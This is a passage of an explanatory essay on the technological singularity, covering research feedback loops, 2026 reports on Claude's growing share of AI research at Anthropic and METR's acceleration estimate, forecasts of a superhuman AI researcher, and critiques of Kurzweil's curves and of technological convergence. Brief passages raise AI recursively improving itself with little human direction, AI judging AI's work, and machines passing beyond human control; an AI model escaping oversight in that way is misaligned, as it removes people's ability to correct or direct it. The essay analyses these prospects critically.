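Research does have diminishing returns, but that alone isn't enough to stop a runaway. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research and development on computer hardware has brought about five doublings in computing power per dollar. At that rate, every doubling in computing power per dollar takes about 15% more research than the last. If researchers became twice as productive with each one, they would still finish the next in much less time. Diminishing returns would prevent acceleration only if each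 doubling took more than twice as much research as the one before. However, AI that did only the thinking would not bring all five doublings, and the shortfall would depend on how much of the past hardware research was physical work.

Thorstad's objection is stronger when it concerns intelligence itself, because a trillionfold gain in efficiency need not make anything a trillion times more intelligent. Forethought estimates that a gain of about 12 orders of magnitude would bring roughly four jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. Four such jumps would probably still be enormous, but ability could appear to rise much more gradually than effective compute.

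A shortage of computing power could also stop the software loop, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments. Suppose software improved by 1.6 doublings whenever companies doubled both their researchers and their chips, and half of that improvement came from the researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the researchers would bring only 0.8 doublings, and the loop would slow down. Better software partly makes up for this, because it lets the same chips run more experiments. How much it can make up for is one of the main disagreements about a software explosion, and it is hard to settle using estimates from years when companies kept buying more chips.

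### How far had the loop closed by late 2026?

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors with little or no human direction. Some executives said in 2026 that the singularity had already arrived, but the AI company Anthropic was more cautious. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its AI, Claude, was doing a growing share of the work of developing Claude, but added, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable."

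By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company suspects this estimate was also too high.

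Its experiments are more informative than the amount of code. In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster without breaking it. In May 2025 the best version of Claude made the code about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 another version had made it 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is impressive, but the goal is fixed and easy to measure, and the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement.

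In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

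Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made an unhelpful choice and had models suggest a next step instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

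Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. For now, the company considers people better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust.

The company argues, however, that most progress in AI doesn't need brilliant judgement. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along years apart. In between, people make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that kind of work. This argument strongly supports the claim that AI speeds up research, but it gives weaker support to the claim that AI could do research without people, because somebody still has to notice when a whole approach is a dead end.

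Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* followed in September with a more direct measure, which uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes a difficulty with such measures, since companies may use AI systems to judge the work of AI systems.

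### Has progress itself sped up?

A company can automate a lot of work without making faster progress overall. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. The apparent acceleration came partly from a single model, Claude Mythos, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained it.

The best evidence since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto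 freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

Employees using the best internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, but even if it were true, it could be consistent with progress that is only twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

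1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the whole would go about twice as fast. Making that 55% instantaneous would raise the total only to 2.2. Anything beyond that would have to come from the other 45%, which might include the judgement that models still lack. Anthropic had already run into a bottleneck of this kind, because Claude was writing code faster than people could review it.

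METR's figure is uncertain. The benchmark index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The estimate also includes unreleased models that outsiders can't test. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

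Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speedup would risk giving other companies a roadmap. He may be right, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

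Even if the pace has doubled, this doesn't show that r is above 1. As Forethought points out, handing research over to AI speeds up progress for a while whether or not the loop can sustain itself. If returns are too low, the pace drops again after the handover. A doubling while people still direct the work could therefore be either the start of an explosion or a temporary boost.

### The November 2026 forecasts

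METR's report led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI progress. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

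They inferred from METR's figures that AI by itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then extended several recent trends and got dates for a superhuman AI researcher from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also ran simulations with their existing model of AI progress and kept only those that matched this speedup. Half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, but the dates moved later when the simulations also had to match a slower pace in May.

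The agreement between these methods is less reassuring because several of them rely on data from the same company, and some on employees' estimates of their own productivity. The model had also failed its most recent test. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup of at least 1.7 by November. Keeping only the rare simulations that happened to match may work if they matched for the right reasons, but Lifland and colleagues had not yet worked out why the model was wrong.

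The group's dates have also moved both ways. In April 2025 it published a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027. At the end of that year, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, it postponed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's dates only slightly in August. Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but revisions this large suggest that the evidence isn't yet enough to settle on a date.

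Others who take the possibility seriously are less sure about 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date dramatically. The doubling example supports his warning. If each doubling took 0.9 times as long as the last instead of 0.7, the infinity would come after 120 months instead of 40, and at 1.0 it would never come.

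## What did Ray Kurzweil mean, and how have his curves and dates held up?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for software that recognises text and speech, predicted human-level AI for 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a Singularity around 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He has hardly changed these dates, while most people who forecast human-level AI have changed theirs repeatedly. He started studying trends in technology after noticing that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. Both of his dates rest on accelerating change, so it matters whether his curves have held up.

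### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's basic idea is that people use the results of each stage of progress to produce the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gives the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil calls a method a paradigm and describes its growth as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off as the method reaches its limit. Another method then takes over and the growth continues. By his count, computing had already gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before it reached integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law, which describes only integrated circuits, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional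 circuits to take over.

His mathematics starts from two assumptions. The computing power V that a fixed sum buys is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. New knowledge, in turn, arrives at a speed proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = kW,

which is ordinary exponential growth. The result depends on the second assumption being exactly right. If the speed were proportional to a power of V slightly below 1, growth would be slower than exponential. If the power were slightly above 1, knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's main support for the model is that its curve fits the past.

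In fact, past growth was faster than this equation allows, so he added spending on computers, N, which also grows exponentially:

dW/dt = kNW.

The growth rate now rises over time, which produces a double exponential. The solution printed in the essay is slightly wrong, because it simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but the curve Kurzweil fitted to the data is a true double exponential. Even a double exponential is finite at every date, so it contains no mathematical singularity.

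Kurzweil applied the law to progress in general as well as to computers. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Doubling exactly every ten years gives about 14,800 years, but he expected the doublings to speed up. The arithmetic is reasonable, but the claim is almost impossible to check because progress has no unit and is much harder to measure than the price of computing.

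### Working through the computing curve

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century by how many calculations per second they performed for each $1,000 of their price. The formula he fitted to them is

P = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11),

where P is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y. For the year 2000, the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. Other years follow in the same way:

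| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain in about 2023 and of ten billion brains in about 2049.

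By Kurzweil's own later figures, computing power has grown more slowly than his curve predicted. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. That gain is enormous, but it is only about a twentieth of the 220,000-fold gain the formula gives for 2005 to 2023. He now gives the doubling time as sixteen months. In 2001 and 2005 he gave it as about a year, and it should have shortened since then.

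He also reports a 1.6 trillion-fold gain since 1959, or a doubling every 19 months. So by his own numbers, computing has been getting cheaper at a fairly steady exponential rate for over sixty years, with little sign of the second exponential. In 2001 he stressed that his machines did not form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which would mean simple exponential growth, but in 2024 he described the trend as "a roughly straight line".

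Others have measured even slower growth. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper, or three to five years per doubling, with no sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the AI chips that companies bought improved by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 21 months. By the end of 2025, $1,000 of these chips performed about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second. Kurzweil had forecast 10¹⁶ calculations per second for 2020. Even if every bit-operation counts as a full calculation, the chips reached only about a seventh of that five years later, although consumer chips may offer more for the money.

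The curve still has defenders. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds a recent graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and finds that the trend continued essentially unabated from 1900 to 2023. That description is fair, but the chart covers more than twenty orders of magnitude, so a twentyfold shortfall is hard to see on it. The chart is good evidence that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but it is a poor tool for predicting specific dates.

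### A merger with machines

In 2005 Kurzweil defined the Singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed. He expected it to complete a merger between human thought and technology. Billions of tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would connect its neurons to computers. A person's biological intelligence would stay about the same while the nonbiological part grew every year, until most thinking was no longer biological. In his 2024 book, he predicts that people will connect the upper layers of their brains to the cloud in the 2030s.

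Kurzweil expects human-level AI first, in 2029. His usual standard for it is the Turing test, in which judges chat by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He puts the Singularity about sixteen years later, so he doesn't expect machines to take over as soon as they match us, but he does expect something like an intelligence explosion in between. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes machines redesigning themselves faster and faster until "unenhanced human intelligence" can no longer follow. He expects most people to be enhanced by then and taking part.

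For the same reason, he thinks change will look infinitely fast only to people who have not merged with machines. In 2005 he wrote that growth rates would remain finite, and in 2024 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor for our current inability to understand such a radical change. He also disagrees with Vinge about the opaque wall. Kurzweil finds it hard to see past the Singularity, but he thinks people can still say meaningful things about life after it.

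Kurzweil sometimes writes as if one part of the exponential curve were special. In 2005 he thought technology was beginning to reach "the knee of the curve", and in 2024 he placed its "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s. But where an exponential appears to bend depends on the scale of the chart, so the bend can't be evidence that the Singularity is near.

The idea of a merger gave the word a more hopeful meaning. Good had expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind, and Vinge had feared "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", a phrase Kurzweil quotes. Kurzweil expected superhuman intelligences to seem like "our devoted servants", and thought that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". That last claim is partly a matter of definition. If every machine that descends from human technology counts as human, then machines can never replace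 humanity, whatever they do to the people alive today. I doubt anybody worried about AI would find this reassuring.

He has not dropped the threat entirely. In the 2001 essay, he describes progress getting "out of our control", and in 2024 he warned that human survival is in question if people handle the change badly. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he describes 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". It is hard to see how AI could be both an extension of ourselves and out of our control.

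### Where does 2045 come from?

Kurzweil got the date by comparing computers with brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computers.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new computers will perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains. On more generous assumptions, the figure is 10²⁹.
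4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so one year's new computers will perform 10³⁵. This is a billion times as many as all human brains.

Kurzweil considers the last of these profound enough to be called a Singularity. His date depends on this threshold, and AI Impacts could not see why it should be a billion, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough.

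The timing also depends heavily on the second exponential. To get from step 3 to step 4, the computing power the world produces each year has to grow by a factor of between a million and a billion in about 14 years. That takes 20 to 30 doublings, or one every six to eight months. At the sixteen-month pace in Kurzweil's latest book, those doublings would take 27 to 40 years, and the Singularity would arrive between the late 2050s and the early 2070s. Each tenfold increase in spending would bring it forward by only about four and a half years.

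Better software could matter far more than better hardware. Effective compute would grow a billionfold in less than eight years at the three-month doubling time Forethought gives. I would not put much weight on 2045, because it looks too early if we count only hardware and possibly too late if we also count software.

It isn't clear what the merger would multiply. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, Kurzweil says that by 2045 the intelligence of the whole human and machine civilisation will have grown a billionfold. In the 2024 book, he says people's minds will expand "many millions-fold". Nobody can check either number directly without a scale of intelligence.

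### How Kurzweil's Singularity reached the public

The idea first spread among enthusiasts. In February 2001, Molloy copied Kurzweil's whole text to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group devoted to overcoming human limits through technology, in case it disappeared from the web (*Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, 2001). When the book came out four years later, it reached the top of Amazon's science bestsellers (*Progress at light speed*, The Christian Science Monitor). By 2020 it had sold 255,000 copies and appeared in 17 languages, according to a summary in Kurzweil's anniversary essays (2020).

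Kurzweil used "singularitarian" for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had already used the term more strictly for people who work to bring about superhuman intelligence. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which began holding conferences called Singularity Summits in 2006. Kurzweil often spoke at them.

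In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California. It is not an accredited university, and it became known for short courses on "exponential technologies" for executives, who could learn about cheap sensors and gene sequencing without accepting Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045. The school made the word "singularity" respectable in business, but also much vaguer. Yudkowsky's institute, meanwhile, concentrated on the danger that superhuman AI might kill everyone, and in 2013 it dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

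By then the public meaning was already confused. In October 2011, two websites introduced the same article criticising Kurzweil with different explanations of the Singularity. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) explained it as "the melding of mind with machine", which is Kurzweil's meaning. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* explained it as the point when AI becomes more intelligent than people, which is close to Vinge's.

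### Modis on milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's broadest claim is that the pace of change has accelerated throughout the history of life. His best-known chart plots major events, such as the first cells, language, writing and the personal computer, by how long ago each happened and how long the next one took to arrive. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line.

Critics suspected Kurzweil of choosing events that fit. He replied by combining fifteen lists from other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got the same line. The physicist Theodore Modis had grouped events from such lists into 28 clusters to remove the noise, and Kurzweil used those too.

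Averaging many lists reduces their random errors but not a bias they all share. People remember the recent past in more detail, so they tend to list more events from the last century than from any century of the Stone Age. Suppose somebody picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes even if nothing has accelerated. Someone with the same habit in the Middle Ages would have found that history was speeding up towards their own lifetime.

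Something like this happens in Kurzweil's chart. He puts two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, about half of the time since life began, and 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web, again about half of the time between the personal computer and the book. If every gap is half of the time left before some end date, infinitely many events fit in before that date, which here is roughly when Kurzweil drew the chart. So the line points to a singularity in about 2005, which did not happen. Technology has surely sped up since the Stone Age, but this chart is a bad way to measure how much.

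Modis himself, although Kurzweil used his data, objected that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. He preferred the logistic curve, a kind of S-curve with the equation

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M),

where M is the ceiling. When x is only 1% of M, the quantity grows at 99% of the exponential rate, so the two are almost indistinguishable in real data. Modis argued that what Kurzweil took for the knee could be this stage of a logistic curve, with only about a hundredfold growth still to come.

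Kurzweil answers that each paradigm does follow an S-curve, but the next one then takes over. For computing, this has been right for over a century, and critics who extrapolated from the limits of a single technology were repeatedly wrong. But his answer holds only if another paradigm always arrives in time. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, which he thinks is more than a century away. The recent problem seems milder, since new kinds of chips did keep the growth going, but more slowly than he expected.

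### Allen and the complexity of the brain

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published their criticism in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They accepted that hardware would improve but doubted that software would keep up. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045. They considered the brain especially hard to understand because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated it turns out to be.

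Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scientists can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Kurzweil, also in *MIT Technology Review*, replied that the brain must be simpler than it looks. The human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression, so the brain's hundred trillion connections have to come from a much smaller set of repeated patterns. This is a good argument that the brain has a compact design, but such a design can still be extremely hard to work out. A brain's growth also depends on a great deal of experience that is not in the genome.

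Both sides overestimated how much AI would depend on understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would be slow. In 2005 Kurzweil expected a detailed understanding of every brain region within two decades, and as of December 2026 neuroscientists are nowhere near it. But AI advanced without that understanding, as engineers trained large neural networks using enormous amounts of text and computing power. This approach is closest to the from-scratch route that Allen and Greaves had thought unpromising.

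Kurzweil had also described something like this route, although he found copying the brain more compelling. In 2001 he suggested training massively parallel neural networks to understand language. He predicted that computers would read on their own by the second decade of the century and could then read all of the world's literature. Language models did roughly that, a few years late. In the 2024 book he argues that neural networks with many layers weren't practical until computing was cheap enough. His emphasis on hardware looks much better here than his emphasis on brain scans.

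### Who is keeping score?

Kurzweil often points to his record. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups add up to the 86% accuracy rate that Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* and many other articles repeat. "Essentially correct" included predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two of the deadline.

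Independent scores are much lower. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers from LessWrong to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a scale from true to false. They rated about 42% as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the 2019 predictions, volunteers rated more than half as simply false. The graders had no reputation at stake, but they were not experts in every subject and had to interpret some vague wording.

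The choice of what to count explains some of the difference. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear, glasses and contact lenses would write images onto people's retinas, and fast wireless internet would be available everywhere at all times. The wireless forecast was fairly good for rich cities. The others were badly wrong if applied to ordinary life, though a generous grader could point to laboratory prototypes. Kurzweil often names the right technology but greatly overestimates how quickly people will adopt it.

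He has done worst on medicine. In the questions and answers, he expected biotechnology to let people overcome most major diseases in the 2010s. At a 2003 conference, the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten years. Highly effective weight-loss drugs, which work largely by making people want to eat less, came into use about 18 years later, so Kurzweil's estimate was too early but closer than Watson's.

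None of these scores is weighted by difficulty. A forecaster could get 95% by making easy predictions, such as that phones will improve, even though one correct forecast of human-level AI would be worth more than a hundred of them.

### The 2029 forecast in December 2026

That forecast now looks very good. Kurzweil recalls that a 2018 survey of AI experts gave an aggregate date of around 2060. By May 2022, the forecast on the website Metaculus was also 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026, which, he observed, put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp". Even if Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is several years too optimistic, Kurzweil's date would be about right, though most experts had considered it far too early.

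Whether Kurzweil's prediction comes true depends on how it is read. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". The best AI systems of December 2026 still fail at some things that ordinary people find easy, and robots are much further from matching human hands. If the prediction is taken literally, three years may not be enough to fulfil it.

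The Turing test has a clearer deadline. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass by 2029, under rules much stricter than the usual few minutes of chat. Three judges each question the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, and the computer has to fool at least two of the judges. Kurzweil points out that a machine that solved any mathematics problem instantly would give itself away, so to pass, it would have to pretend to be less capable than it is. AI companies have little reason to train their best systems to do this, so Kurzweil could lose the bet even if he is right about human-level AI.

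## When do converging technologies amount to a singularity?

Kurzweil expected progress in computing to spread to every field that uses computers, until those fields together transformed life. Technologies have long converged, but most convergences only produce some useful goods and make a few firms rich. Convergence becomes a runaway process only if the combined technologies speed up their own improvement, although it might cause a break in history even without that feedback.

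Economic historians, media scholars and science planners have each used "convergence" for something different. Only the planners came close to describing a singularity.

### Guns, sewing machines and bicycles

In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1963) applied the idea to industries that sell unrelated products but make them in much the same way. Manufacturers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles, for example, all have to shape large numbers of metal parts precisely enough to fit together.

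American gun makers solved many of these problems first. The armoury at Harper's Ferry was forging parts in shaped dies by 1827, and sewing-machine makers took up the technique in 1856. In 1878 Albert Pope produced his first Columbia bicycle in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. Bicycles then required better grinding machines, because a ball bearing works well only if its balls are hard, perfectly round and all the same size. By 1905 many firms that had made only bicycles five years earlier were mainly making cars.

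Makers of machine tools, such as lathes and grinders, solved a problem for a customer in one industry and then sold the solution to customers in others. A lathe developed for bicycle hubs, for example, was later used to shape crankpins for locomotives. *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies this analysis to computing and communications, emphasising how competing suppliers learn collectively and build up a pool of knowledge.

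The machine-tool industry of nineteenth-century Connecticut had a feedback loop, because machine tools make the parts of other machine tools, and a more accurate lathe helps to make a still more accurate one. But people had to think of each improvement, pay for it and find customers for it, so using machines to make machines was not enough to cause runaway improvement.

### One box for everything

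In *Technologies of Freedom* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, described a "convergence of modes" in communications. Each medium once had its own physical system and its own use. Pool saw this arrangement breaking down because one cable could carry several services and one service could reach people in several ways. He did not think the process would end in a single system, and wrote that there is "no immutable law of growing convergence".

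In *Worship at the Altar of Convergence*, the introduction to his 2006 book *Convergence Culture*, the media scholar Henry Jenkins calls Pool the prophet of media convergence but is less interested in the cables. For Jenkins, convergence is the flow of content across many platforms, the cooperation between media industries, and audiences' habit of going almost anywhere for the entertainment they want. In *Welcome to Convergence Culture* (2006), on his website, he calls it a shift in "cultural logic". A fan who watches a series, argues about it online and films a sequel is taking part in convergence, whether on one device or several.

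Jenkins called the belief that all media will eventually reach us through one device the "Black Box Fallacy". His own living room was filling up with boxes, including a video recorder, a cable box, a DVD player and two game systems. But when he tried to buy a mobile phone that only made calls, the sales clerks laughed at him.

Twenty years later, the black box looks like less of a fallacy. For most people, the smartphone has replaced the separate music player, pocket camera and satellite navigator. But they often also own a laptop, a television and a games console, so Jenkins was right that convergence has no obvious endpoint.

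In a book review, Sinnreich (2007) described the dream of one medium for every kind of message as an "all-encompassing singularity". Here, "singularity" means only that many media merge into one. This requires neither accelerating technological progress nor superhuman minds, so a sufficiently capable phone could arguably qualify.

### Improving humans from the molecules up

The most ambitious version of convergence came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce organised in December 2001. The resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, covered nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC).

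These fields were supposed to meet at the nanoscale, the scale of atoms and molecules. Nerve cells and computer chips both consist of molecules, so engineers who could arrange molecules precisely might be able to connect the two. The report's title gave the purpose as "Improving Human Performance". Contributors imagined fast links between brains and machines that would change factory work and "ensure military superiority". One proposed a new sense, the "Giant UpLoad Process" or GULP, that would let a person take in a whole book at once.

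This is closer to Vinge's intelligence amplification than to an intelligence explosion. Technology would make people more capable, but the plan did not require each improvement to bring the next one sooner.

The European Commission asked 25 experts for a response, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as their rapporteur. Their report, *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004), defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". For example, nanotechnology gives biologists new probes and sensors, and biology gives nanotechnologists ways to recognise particular cells and carry things to them. Computing helps both by modelling processes too complex to work out by hand.

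The "common goal" is the important part of this definition because somebody has to choose it. A Canadian plan's goals were health, food and ecosystems, while a Norwegian researcher suggested using converging technologies to improve salmon waters. The European group recommended choosing many such goals in public, with social scientists involved. It preferred engineering "for the mind and for the body", such as tools that help people make better decisions, to engineering the mind and body themselves. It also wanted a strict separation from military research. According to the European Union's *Final Report Summary* (CORDIS), people came to see this as the official European approach, although some Commission staff kept promoting quite different ideas.

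If the group was right, convergence is a poor basis for dating a singularity. Technologies would converge where governments and companies paid to make them converge, and those priorities can change in ways that can't be predicted by extending a curve.

The experts also noticed that their definition made convergence sound unlimited, since each discipline they added seemed to increase the power of the rest. So they listed limits. The most interesting is that some problems may have no physical solution. Even if cheap sensors let patients monitor their own health completely, some illness would still have social causes, and a patient who felt terrible might feel even worse after the sensors detected nothing wrong.

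### Kurzweil's three revolutions, and Nordmann's complaint

Kurzweil describes three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He uses "robotics" mainly to mean superhuman AI, which he considers the most powerful of the three. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he moves straight from Moore's law to DNA sequencing, memory, communications, the Internet and miniaturisation. He thinks progress in a field becomes exponential once the field becomes an information technology.

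Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected to this step. Moore's law held for so long partly because chip makers adopted it as a target and spent huge sums to meet it. Nobody has a comparable plan for cognitive science. He also argued that exponential growth on some measure can fall far short of exponential growth in benefits. A "lab on a chip" takes many measurements from one drop of blood, but doctors already have more data than they can use.

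The history of DNA sequencing supports both men's arguments. The cost of reading a human genome fell from millions of dollars in 2007 to around a thousand dollars within about a decade, much faster than Moore's law would predict. New treatments have arrived far more slowly, because understanding a gene and testing a drug still take years.

Nordmann's best example was brain-computer links. People could transmit 2 bits a minute through them in 2002 and 40 bits, enough for five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts extrapolated that the links would match speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending those bits took far more concentration than talking, and that removing the need for it would require much better knowledge of how thoughts relate to brain processes.

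He was right about 2020 but too pessimistic about the method. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported using electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak clearly to turn her attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, well over a third of the speed of conversation. A neural network learned to decode the signals for moving her mouth, so the researchers didn't have to understand her thoughts in general. This was a convergence of neuroscience, electronics and AI, but neither the extrapolators nor their critic had described how it would work.

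He also explained why researchers on joint projects are prone to exaggeration. Specialists are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own field, but in a collaboration they have to take their partners' claims on trust. The risks also compound. If a plan needs breakthroughs in four fields, and each has an independent 70% chance of arriving in time, the chance that all four will is 24%.

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticised how ethical debates treat such plans. Somebody begins with "if this technology becomes possible" and ends with "then we must prepare for it now", dropping the "if". Nordmann thought ethical concern was too scarce to waste on incredible futures. This is a fair complaint about bad forecasting, but a remote possibility may still deserve attention if it would be disastrous. One of his examples, that machines might gain enough agency to raise questions of legal responsibility,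 has come true now that AI agents do long tasks on their own.

### What a runaway needs

The European definition describes technologies that help one another, which sounds like a feedback loop. Some simple mathematics shows when such a loop would run away. Let a and b be the levels of two technologies, and suppose that

da/dt = 0.1 × a^0.5 × b^h and db/dt = 0.1 × b^0.5 × a^h.

The power of 0.5 represents diminishing returns. If one technology stood still, the other would go on improving, but each doubling would take longer than the last. The number h measures how much each technology helps the other. If both start at 1, they stay equal, so each follows

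dx/dt = 0.1 × x^(0.5 + h).

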